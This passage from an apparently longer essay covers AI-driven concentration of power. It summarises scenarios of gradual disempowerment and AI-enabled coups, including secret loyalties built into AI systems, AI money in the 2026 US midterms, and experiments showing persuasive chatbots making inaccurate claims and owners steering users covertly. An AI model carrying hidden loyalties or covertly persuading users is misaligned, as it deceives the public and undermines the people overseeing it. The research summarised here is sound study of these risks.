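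There is no record of past cases to check guesses like these against. Breaking the problem into steps still helps because critics can see which step to challenge, and the ranking of the routes is probably more reliable than the percentages. The Pentagon dispute fits the claim that a government has the means to stop a company. There is less reason to be confident that a government would be watching, because the September commitment left the audits to the companies.

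The ranking also shows that government is a limited safeguard. Giving a president more power over AI companies reduces the 8-point risk but might increase the larger ones.

### How economic power could become political control

People can seize power without breaking any law. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, the Forethought researcher who wrote its article on power concentration, described a quieter route.

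Her account begins with a few companies and governments that have much better AI than everyone else. She suggests thinking of their AI systems as extra employees, so that some organisations suddenly become ten or a hundred times larger while the rest stay the same size. The larger organisations still compete by making deals, planning ahead and turning public opinion against opponents, but they are far better at it than anyone who might object. Inside each organisation, leaders lay off staff who might have argued with them and use AI systems that obey them instead.

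Like Laine, Hadshar expects AI to make it much easier to turn money into work. That work would bring in more money, which would pay for more copies of the AI. She adds that human organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size, a limit she doesn't expect AI workforces to have.

In Hadshar's scenario, the United States still holds elections. Small groups inside the parties still pick the candidates, but they rely increasingly on AI systems from the big technology companies, and these systems favour candidates the companies like. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete by promising to hand out the most. Voters are getting richer and don't mind. A handful of people settle foreign policy, decide where investment goes, and influence what everyone else believes.

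Suppose a nurse wants to vote for a candidate who would break up the AI companies. No such candidate reaches the ballot, and she never learns why. She can still vote, and officials count her vote honestly, but she has lost most of her political agency. This is more plausible than elections being abolished, because no one has to give an order that others might refuse.

The choice of candidates is the doubtful step. A party with unhappy voters would have a reason to check its software for bias, and if it suspected any, it could switch to a rival supplier. That protection fails if all the suppliers lean the same way, which they could do without conspiring, since every AI company would probably prefer low taxes on AI and few limits on its use. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing workers to push laws and public opinion in that direction. Campaign spending by AI companies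 is an early form of this, and researchers can already measure it.

The interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that rich companies have always had political influence and that earlier waves of automation also enriched a few owners. Hadshar agreed that she was predicting something far more extreme than anything in the past. She said that if AI stopped improving today, she would expect only moderate concentration, of a kind that has happened before. Her case therefore depends on AI that can replace human labour. In *New 80k problem profile*, she cautions that her article does not present a consensus view.

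*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines open seizures of power and identifies three conditions that could let someone stage a coup without the cooperation of soldiers and officials. Leaders could have AI systems that are loyal to them personally instead of to the law, someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others rely on, or a few people could have sole access to the most capable AI. The paper recommends clear rules for legitimate use, technical measures to enforce them, and making sure that several independent groups have powerful AI.

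The coup paper, the profile and the percentages all come from people working with one small organisation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams.

### Whether rivals and open models keep power divided

The opposing view is that no group will get far enough ahead to do any of this. At least five American companies are at or near the front, and Chinese companies are not far behind. Scenarios in which one chief executive takes over usually start with that person's company far ahead. If several rivals have AI of similar quality, each can investigate the others, warn the public about them and sell AI to their victims. Similarly, neither Washington nor Beijing would stand by while the other took over the world.

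Some AI is also free to copy. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it work, so anybody with suitable hardware can run it without permission. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* credits such models with preventing power concentration, but adds that societies need strong defences against their misuse.

The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best public ones by a few months. They are further behind the real frontier, because the leading companies have stronger models they have not released. A lag of a few months also matters more as progress speeds up. When the length of tasks AI could finish doubled every seven months, a model six months behind could handle tasks a little over half as long as the leader's. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it handles tasks about a third as long.

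Access to hardware is probably a bigger problem than the lag. A nurses' union could download an excellent model and run a few copies of it, while the hospital company it negotiates with rents fifty thousand. Open models spread knowledge of how to do things more evenly than the capacity to do them. Competing AI companies also rent data centres from the same few owners, so there is less competition in hardware than in models.

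The argument from rivalry is strongest against the 25-person outcome. Five companies and two superpowers that distrust one another are hard to merge into one small ruling group without a war or a very lopsided technical lead. The argument is much weaker as a reason to think ordinary people would keep their influence. Medieval Europe had hundreds of competing lords, but their rivalry did little for most peasants, except where a lord needed their labour enough to bid for it. Rivalry among AI owners would help people who had something the owners wanted, such as votes in a country where the winner of an election really governs.

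Open models offer a protection that competition between AI companies alone does not, because their developers cannot take them back. An opposition party, a newspaper or a union could keep using its copy even if every AI company refused to serve it. It would still need somewhere to run the model, though, and a government could try to stop it by putting pressure on the owners of the data centres.

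## Money and votes in politics, including the 2026 US elections

AI can only take away influence that people already have. Some political scientists have argued that the average American has almost none, though their argument is weaker than it first looked. If they are right, AI owners could gain a great deal of power without ordinary voters losing much. In November 2026, American voters had a direct chance to reject candidates backed by AI owners' money.

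### The odds that one vote decides

A US presidential candidate needs a majority of the electoral votes, and nearly every state gives all of its votes to whoever wins there. One person's vote therefore decides the election only if their state would otherwise tie and the national result depends on that state. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated both probabilities by simulating the 2008 election 10,000 times using polls from late October, then multiplied them.

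The average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the presidential election. The odds were best in New Hampshire, New Mexico, Virginia and Colorado, at about 1 in 10 million, and closer to 1 in a billion in California, New York and Texas. There was an 18 percent chance that the winner would need California's 55 electoral votes, but only a 1 in 100 million chance that the state would tie in that case. New Hampshire's electoral votes were less than 1 percent likely to be needed, but if they were, the chance of a tie there was 1 in 70,000.

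Voting can still be worthwhile with such a small chance of changing the result, because so much depends on it. Suppose a nurse believes that one candidate's policies would leave each of 300 million Americans $100 better off. That is $30 billion in total, and a 1 in 60 million chance of securing it is worth $500. Her own share of that $500 is far less than a cent, so it gives her a reason to vote only if she cares about other people. The value of her vote also depends on how likely she is to be right. If she is only 60 percent sure, and choosing wrongly would do as much harm as choosing rightly would do good, her vote is worth $100.

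Very close elections go to a recount, which can change the winner. In Minnesota's 2008 Senate race, Al Franken trailed by 215 votes after the first count and eventually won by 312. A single vote still matters in such races because it slightly improves a candidate's chance of surviving a recount at every close margin, and these small improvements add up. Gelman and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model that allowed for disputed ballots gave roughly the same odds of one vote deciding an election as the simple model did.

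A vote usually counts for more in a small election. The philosopher Toby Ord worked out a minimum for the chance that one vote is decisive, which Gelman (2024) discusses in a blog post. It is

2u/n

where n is the number of voters and u is the underdog's chance of winning. Ord assumes only that the forecast has a single peak, so that results become steadily less likely the further they are from the most likely one. A tie is then at least as likely as any particular result in which the underdog wins. There are about n/2 of those results, with a combined probability of u, so the probability of a tie is at least u divided by n/2. In a town with 10,000 voters and an underdog with a 20 percent chance, that comes to 1 in 25,000. The formula promises almost nothing in a one-sided state, where u is close to zero. Gelman notes that the chance of a tie in California is far below 1 in 20 million.

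Groups have much better odds. In 2008, an organisation that got 1,000 more of its supporters to vote in New Mexico would have had about a 1 in 6,000 chance of changing who became president. It would have needed 10,000 extra votes for the same chance if they were spread at random across the country.

AI alone would not change this arithmetic much, but it could change what an election decides. If AI owners settled foreign policy and investment no matter who won, the choice of president would matter less, even though the nurse's chance of deciding it stayed the same.

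### Whose opinions become policy

Choosing who wins an election gives people influence only if the winner then does roughly what they want. Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, checked this using 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular change in federal policy. They recorded whether the government made each change within four years, then compared the outcomes with the views of middle-income people and people at the 90th income percentile, and with the positions of powerful interest groups.

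Middle-income people's views predicted policy well on their own, but predicted almost nothing once Gilens and Page also accounted for affluent people's views and interest groups' positions. A proposal had about a 30 percent chance of becoming policy whether a small minority or a large majority of middle-income people wanted it. The chance rose from 18 percent when a fifth of affluent people supported a proposal to 45 percent when four-fifths did, and from 16 percent when five interest groups strongly opposed it to 47 percent when five strongly supported it. Gilens and Page concluded that ordinary citizens have "little or no independent influence on policy at all".

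Ordinary people often get their way even if they have no independent influence and politicians respond only to the affluent, because middle-income and affluent people often want the same things. The affluent people in the data had household incomes of about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars, and Gilens and Page used them as an imperfect stand-in for the truly rich. All three influences together explained only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes.

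Bashir (2015) re-examined the result early on. The most thorough re-examination, *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026), reports a correlation of 0.94 between the views of middle-income and affluent people, where 1 would be a perfect match. With views this similar, it is very hard to tell whose views politicians are following. Enns finds that the answer Gilens and Page's method gives depends on how far survey errors affected both groups alike, which nobody knows.

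In other work, Gilens had tried to separate the groups by looking only at policies where their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns argues that this produced Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in each part of the data vanishes when the parts are combined.

An invented example shows how. Suppose that, among policies the rich like more than the poor do, the chance of adoption rises from 40 to 50 percent as support among the poor rises from 20 to 40 percent. Among policies the poor like more, it rises from 35 to 45 percent as their support rises from 60 to 80 percent. In both groups, policies with more support from the poor are more likely to be adopted, but a straight line fitted through all four points is flat, as if the views of the poor made no difference.

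Enns then simulated a country in which poor and affluent people had equal influence. Gilens's method estimated the influence of the poor at −0.01 and that of the affluent at 0.49, close to the 0.02 and 0.46 Gilens had found in the real data. After Enns corrected for the paradox, the estimates from the real data became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

This doesn't prove that the two groups have equal influence. When Enns simulated a country in which only affluent people influenced policy, the corrected method still indicated that the poor had influence, because their views overlapped so much with those of the affluent. The data therefore can't show which income group politicians respond to, though they do show that policy follows the views of the public as a whole about as closely as it follows those of business groups. Enns also lists other studies that found similar responsiveness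 to different income groups, including a 2017 study by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien.

I take from this that the American public probably has real influence, but nobody has measured how much of it remains when billionaires disagree with the public. Enns points out that a family at the 90th income percentile could be two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. AI that replaces labour would take away those teachers' leverage along with everybody else's. They would then be in conflict with AI owners, and none of the surveys measured the views of people as rich as those owners.

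### What AI money bought in 2026

The 2026 midterms, in which Americans elected a new Congress, were the first big test of AI owners' money in politics. Most of that money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.

The two main networks took opposite sides on regulation. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. *AI Tried to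 Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the money did not go towards elections.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, where parties choose their candidates. By Sledge's count, $21.3 million of that went to supporting or opposing one candidate for the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th congressional district, Alex Bores. Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Stan's figures are slightly higher, with about $15 million from Public First to support him and over $8.1 million from Leading the Future to oppose him.

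Bores came second. Leading the Future had helped defeat a politician it opposed, which might frighten others who were thinking of regulating AI. But Public First had outspent it by almost two to one and lost, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. With so much money on both sides, we can learn little from the result about what either side's spending achieved.

Both networks then became much more cautious. By late October, they had spent only $8.5 million on the general election, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Five days before the vote, Sledge calculated that just 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers told him that the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

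Their biggest bet on a competitive race in November failed. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan cites a *Fortune* tally in which most Republicans backed by either network lost the closest races. Sam Altman had already said before the vote that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

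AI was not the only reason for these defeats. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so many Republicans would have lost even without an AI company's involvement. Anger about data centres contributed to the Democrats' victories, but it is hard to say how many votes it changed.

Some striking figures about the election also combine AI and cryptocurrency money. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the two industries' side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided, with $74.7 million spent on the races it lost and $28.3 million on those it won. But crypto accounted for $170 million of the $250 million total and AI for only about $79 million. In the most expensive defeat, the crypto industry spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, and he won.

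Crypto's record is still useful because the AI networks copied its methods. Its main super PAC, Fairshake, claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026) shows in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Gilens and Page similarly warn against judging lobbyists by how often they win, since lobbyists may choose fights they expect to win.

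Crypto super PACs got better results for their money in primaries than in general elections. Of the $48.5 million they spent in competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million backed winners. In competitive general-election races, Fairshake lost three out of four. Primaries usually attract fewer voters, and the candidates all belong to the same party, so voters can't choose by party label. If advertising persuades 3,000 people to switch candidates, the margin changes by 10 percentage points when 60,000 people vote, but by only 2 points when 300,000 do.

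Political spending can also buy influence without changing who wins. Most of Leading the Future's general-election spending, about $10 million, went to safe seats. Sledge suggests that the aim may have been to gain a few allies in Congress, because stopping a law can take fewer allies than passing one. We can't judge from the failure in South Carolina whether this worked. The new Congress doesn't sit until January 2027, and election results won't show whether a bill died in committee.

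Earlier research suggests such influence is real but limited. Gilens and Page cite a study by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues of 98 policy fights in Congress, in which the side with more resources had a modest advantage. Those resources included lobbying and membership size as well as campaign money.

AI owners could also afford to spend far more. The Intercept reports that more than $16 billion went into the whole election cycle, so the $79 million was about half a percent of the total. It was also about 0.06 percent of the cash that Anthropic alone had on hand. A company that thought a law threatened its survival could spend a hundred times as much, and AI that is good at persuading voters might make each dollar more effective. Voters might still resist, since more advertising from an unpopular industry can backfire, but the 2026 results don't show how they would respond to spending on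 that scale.

### Data centres on the ballot

On the same day, people in towns and counties across the United States voted directly on data centres. Opponents won 40 of the 41 ballot measures, Stan reports.

This is stronger evidence of voters' power than any of the congressional races. The data centre votes were on a single issue, whereas people could have voted for Andrews in South Carolina because of healthcare, the president or anything else. Party officials and super PACs couldn't keep the issue off the agenda by picking the candidates. The electorates were also small, so a resident who persuaded a few dozen neighbours could make a noticeable difference.

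The residents' leverage came from AI companies' need for land, electricity and permission to build, not from the residents' jobs. The companies would still need all three if they no longer needed any workers, so these votes are one of the few current examples of leverage that people might keep if AI replaces their labour.

Local refusal has a limited effect, though, because a company that one town turns away can build in another town or another country. Refusals in forty places make building slower and more expensive, but stopping it would take refusals in many more. Towns that want the tax revenue also have a reason to accept projects their neighbours refuse.

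Local votes also don't let people decide how fast companies develop AI. On a podcast from The Intercept, Sledge said polls about AI and data centres had changed startlingly over the past year. Polls don't show how much people would give up to slow AI down, or whether they would change their vote over it. But Sledge noticed general-election candidates competing to appear keener on AI safety and regulation, which suggests they expected at least some voters to care.

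### Would voters still win if nobody needed their work?

The midterms give some support to the optimists. When an issue is visible and people dislike what AI owners want, voters can beat a well-funded campaign, at least one of this size. A pessimist can reply that owners' money is most effective where few people watch, in primaries and in the drafting of laws. Both could easily be right, because voters could keep winning on data centres in their own towns while owners got the tax rules they want, which hardly anyone reads.

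Neither view settles what would happen after AI replaces human labour, because the people who voted in 2026 still had jobs, which gave them leverage besides their votes. Nobody can tell from the results how much that leverage mattered.

The threat of automation may have made voters more powerful than usual. Sledge reports that anger about jobs was part of the backlash against AI, and people who fear losing their work have a strong reason to organise while they can still strike.

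Local control over land might outlast the power to strike, but only while the law protects it. Courts and police have to enforce a town's decision against a company that wants to build anyway, and a higher level of government can change who decides. Leading the Future already wants national AI rules that override state laws. If Congress extended such rules to where companies may build, a company could build a data centre in a town that had voted against it.

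## Experiments on persuasion by AI

The AI super PACs lost their biggest contested race in November 2026, but they might get more for their money if they bought AI that persuades people better than human campaigners do. Such AI would also threaten the influence an unemployed nurse could still have by knocking on doors or writing articles.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

The toughest test so far compared AI with people who debate competitively or argue for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, each person rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI system assigned to raise that rating, and then rated the statement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something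 non-political.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points they moved people | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically already held about 10,000 such conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each person was, and nobody scored above AI's average.

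Forty-three of the debaters then came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and look up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They moved people by one point more than before, which could easily be chance.

AI's lead over people in persuasion is fairly new. According to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), earlier studies disagreed about which persuades better, largely because their contexts differed. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that AI was more persuasive than people with a cash incentive to persuade. But in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested 10,417 people and found chatbots no more persuasive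 than campaign videos.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), three of the same researchers, repeated the comparison with newer models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They asked Americans whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay. A campaign video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and a chatbot raised it by 20. This matters because Chen's team at Yale works separately from the overlapping group of researchers behind Hackenburg's studies.

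### Why AI wins

AI seems to out-persuade people mostly by writing more and faster, not by arguing more skillfully. In the debating experiment, AI replied with 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37. Because the limit changed the length, speed and content of the replies together, the experiment can't show which of them matters most.

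An earlier, larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had similar findings. In it, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and the researchers measured how much each change to a model added to its effect on people's opinions.

- Ten times more computing power in training added about 1.6 points.
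- Different finishing by the developer could add more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.
- Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Telling it to appeal to people's moral values made it less persuasive than simply telling it to persuade.
- Information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point.

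A model with everything set for maximum effect would move people by an estimated 16 points on average, and people who disagreed at the start by an estimated 26.

Making the AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. Under those maximum settings, 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. A model told to invent facts was no more persuasive than one without that instruction. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News for *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The inaccuracy probably arises because a model that has to keep making claims runs short of true ones.

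People don't seem to notice when a persuader's claims are false. In the experiment with the debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had made things up. People also felt they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims, just as they did from accurate ones.

The Yale results complicate this account. Telling a model to use information made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect almost in half, from 20 points to 11. The evidence that volume itself matters is stronger, because Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the limit on the AI's output.

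The common fear that AI will sway people by knowing their personal details has less support. The best evidence for it is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated either each other or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. When GPT-4 was given details such as its opponent's age, education and politics, the odds that the opponent would come to agree more with it were 81 percent higher than in debates between people. This means GPT-4 was the more persuasive debater 64 percent of the time when one side was more persuasive than the other. Without the personal details, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than people.

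But the true increase in the odds could plausibly be from 26 to 161 percent, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The format may explain some of the difference between the two studies' results. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences per stage, so it couldn't persuade through the amount it wrote, and information about its opponent may have mattered more.

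### From opinions to votes and signatures

Changing someone's view on a policy is easier than changing their choice of president. Before the 2024 US election, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Science in Poland reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. This was about four times the effect of traditional advertising in the previous two elections.

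The same team ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where the average shift was about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) adds that the effect also reached double digits on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Americans had spent years forming a view of Trump, but few had thought much about psychedelics. If that explains the difference, AI would have the most influence over obscure questions and little-known candidates, where campaign money already has the most effect.

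About a third of the American effect remained a month later. But everyone in these experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out, and they were rating candidates in a survey, not voting. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing ones, even though the researchers had told the chatbots to stick to the facts.

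AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A short conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 13 percentage points in one experiment and 20 in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions the most did not gather the most signatures. The AI mainly changed the opinions of people who had disagreed with the petition, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. A campaign could therefore use AI to get its supporters to act, even if it changed nobody's mind. But signing a petition is a small commitment, and nobody has shown the same effect for a strike or a day of canvassing.

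The last of the experiments with human experts tested something a little more demanding, giving money. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7p, and AI increased it by 21p.

Most of these effects fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months and found that the change in opinion from talking to AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After four and a half months, neither AI nor human persuasion had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A campaign would therefore have to reach voters shortly before an election, or keep talking to them.

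### What a persuaded voter costs

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers paid people to take part in the conversation. A campaign has to find people who will take part, and Chen and colleagues tried to estimate what that would cost. The cost per persuaded voter is the cost of reaching one person divided by the chance that reaching them changes their mind.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed effect in percentage points | Cost per persuaded voter |
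|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ads that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, people recruited through online ads | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, online ads and a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, people from a paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The apparent cost advantage of chatbots over adverts depends on unequal assumptions, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They asked 12 experts how much of an advert's effect in an experiment would survive in real life and used the lowest answer, 1 percent, but assumed that all of a chatbot's effect would survive. With the experts' median answer, 14 percent, an advert would change the minds of 0.7 percent of viewers and a persuaded voter would cost about $7, far less than with any of the chatbots.

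Getting people to talk to an AI is also hard. Fewer than 1 percent of the people who saw the advert offering $1 went on to have a real conversation. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing it to half of all American adults would win about 57,000 votes. The survey panel was cheapest, but it had only about 110,000 American members, enough for about 5,500 votes. Newer models are more persuasive, which lowers the cost per vote, but they don't make people more willing to discuss the minimum wage with an AI.

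Campaigns are looking for ways around this. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that some experimented with AI text messages during the midterms, sometimes to persuade voters. Many voters also turn to chatbots on their own. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), published the day before the election, reported that millions of Americans were asking chatbots for election information, and that the chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Without any campaign paying for it, the companies that run the chatbots already have these conversations with voters.

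### When a chatbot's owner takes a side

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment. Users noticed immediately. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a subtler owner could influence users more effectively.

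Researchers built a chatbot that 3,160 registered voters in three US states used for everyday tasks. After four weeks, it began arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, but only when the subject came up naturally. Other users had an unaltered chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by one open conversation. If the question had been on a ballot, the hidden campaign would have changed about 1 percent of votes and the open conversation about 21 percent. The hidden campaign's effect was too small to distinguish from chance in this experiment.

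Hidden persuasion did badly because the chatbot had few chances to attempt it. Velez and colleagues chose basic income as the topic because they expected it to come up often, and they added news stories and suggested questions to bring it up more. Even so, 40 percent of the users in that group never saw it mentioned. Those who did usually got a couple of sentences about it in a conversation about something else. They also became slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and slightly less willing to recommend it, so an owner who pushed harder would risk losing customers.

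This is the best evidence against the idea that AI owners could secretly change the public's political views. It doesn't cover users who raise a political subject themselves. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues told the chatbot to present social media favourably and paid users to discuss social media with it. That moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as much as the hidden campaign, and over half of the effect remained three weeks later. Slanted answers to political questions are therefore a bigger danger than political remarks inserted into recipes.

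Such questions are a small share of what people ask. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and 0.01 percent asked for advice on how to vote. At that rate, a chatbot with 500 million American conversations a week would still get 50,000 weekly requests for voting advice.

Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions. A determined owner could also train the model itself to persuade, and continue the persuasion for years. But hidden persuasion has to appear in the replies, so outsiders could detect it by regularly asking the same questions and comparing the answers.

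Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when campaigns rely on a company's AI, the company can also decide which positions the AI will argue for. This would give the company influence even if every campaign could buy the same service. There is little sign of companies limiting their AI in this way on ordinary policy questions. In the Yale experiments of 2025, models from four companies argued both for and against a higher minimum wage and cheaper college for illegal immigrants, and refused only once in thousands of conversations. The companies might be less even-handed about a tax on AI.

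Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model, of a kind that can run on a laptop, about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. They used a second model, which had learned from earlier conversations which replies changed people's minds, to pick the best of at least 12 drafts. They take this as a sign that groups with little computing power could build very persuasive AI. But the model that picked the replies was also a version of GPT-4o, so this method still depended on OpenAI.

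### If opinion became cheap to buy

Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, uses a mathematical model to study what an elite would do if it could change public opinion cheaply. The elite cares which policies win, and public opinion decides that. When persuasion is expensive, the elite has to take people's views more or less as they are, but as the cost falls, it can increasingly choose them. The model predicts that an elite that influences opinion will push the public towards an even split, and will do so faster when persuasion is cheaper.

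An elite might want a divided public because it is cheaper to steer. Suppose, as an invented example, that a country has 100 million voters, each costs $50 to persuade, and the elite may change its mind about a policy next year. If it has built up 70 percent support for the policy, reversing that majority means persuading about 20 million people to switch sides, which costs about $1 billion. If support is only 51 percent, it has to persuade just over 1 million, which costs about $50 million.

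The prediction depends on its assumption about what persuasion costs. Chen's experiments suggest that persuading one voter costs tens of dollars and that few voters can be persuaded at that price. In Velez's experiments, hidden persuasion had almost no effect. A rival elite would also complicate the prediction, because it could tip an evenly divided public just as cheaply.

### AI that corrects false beliefs

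The same ability can make people harder to fool. In a review that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. That effect is larger than the effect of the open conversation about basic income, even though many people assume that argument can't change such beliefs. If most voters could check a politician's or an AI owner's claims with an accurate chatbot that would answer as many questions as they had, persuasive AI might strengthen democracy.

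However, the technique can also work for falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories. In their own experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Since people can barely tell the difference, accuracy depends mostly on whoever builds and instructs the model. The hopeful result therefore requires at least one widely used chatbot whose owner doesn't want to mislead people, or an accurate open model.

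Suspicion offers people some protection against persuasion by AI. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and it persuaded them less when they saw it as politically biased. But in one of Chen and colleagues' early experiments, it made no difference whether the chatbot said it was an AI or claimed to be human. People apparently don't mind a machine arguing with them as long as they think it is fair. Unfortunately, a politician could therefore make an accurate chatbot less persuasive just by calling it biased.

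### Could a campaigner without AI still compete?

In a text conversation with a stranger, a human campaigner would now usually be less persuasive than an AI. The nurse has a better chance on a doorstep. AI's advantage disappeared when it was limited to human speed, and speech would impose a similar limit, since nobody can listen to 300 words in a second. A talking machine might therefore be no more convincing than a good canvasser, but this is a guess because these studies tested only text. The nurse also knows her neighbours and colleagues, and messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. Hackenburg's experiments didn't test this, because all the persuaders were strangers.

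Her bigger problem is reach. She can hold perhaps a dozen good conversations in an evening, while a company or a rich campaign could hold a million at once if people were willing to talk. She could use AI too, and Hackenburg and colleagues think cheap persuasion might help small charities and activists compete with better-funded rivals. AI would make her messages as good as anyone's, but it wouldn't give her an audience.

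None of these experiments had AI from both sides argue with the same voters through a whole campaign and then recorded how they voted. The two sides' effects might cancel out, as those of rival adverts often seem to, or the side with more conversations might win. No one has followed people who have relied on one company's assistant for years, for their work and health as well as their politics. They might trust it far more than the participants trusted a chatbot they had used for a few weeks, and the company would have many more chances to influence them.

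## Studies of AI in art, philosophy and mathematics, and of why human work gains influence

A song or novel can take decades to change anything, while an AI canvasser has to change someone's mind within one conversation. Songs and novels also often affect people who never hear or read them, because other musicians and writers borrow from them. People could therefore keep their influence even if AI wrote better songs, novels and philosophical arguments than anyone alive. Whether they do depends on how much of a work's influence comes from its quality.

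### Blind tests of poems, pictures and fiction

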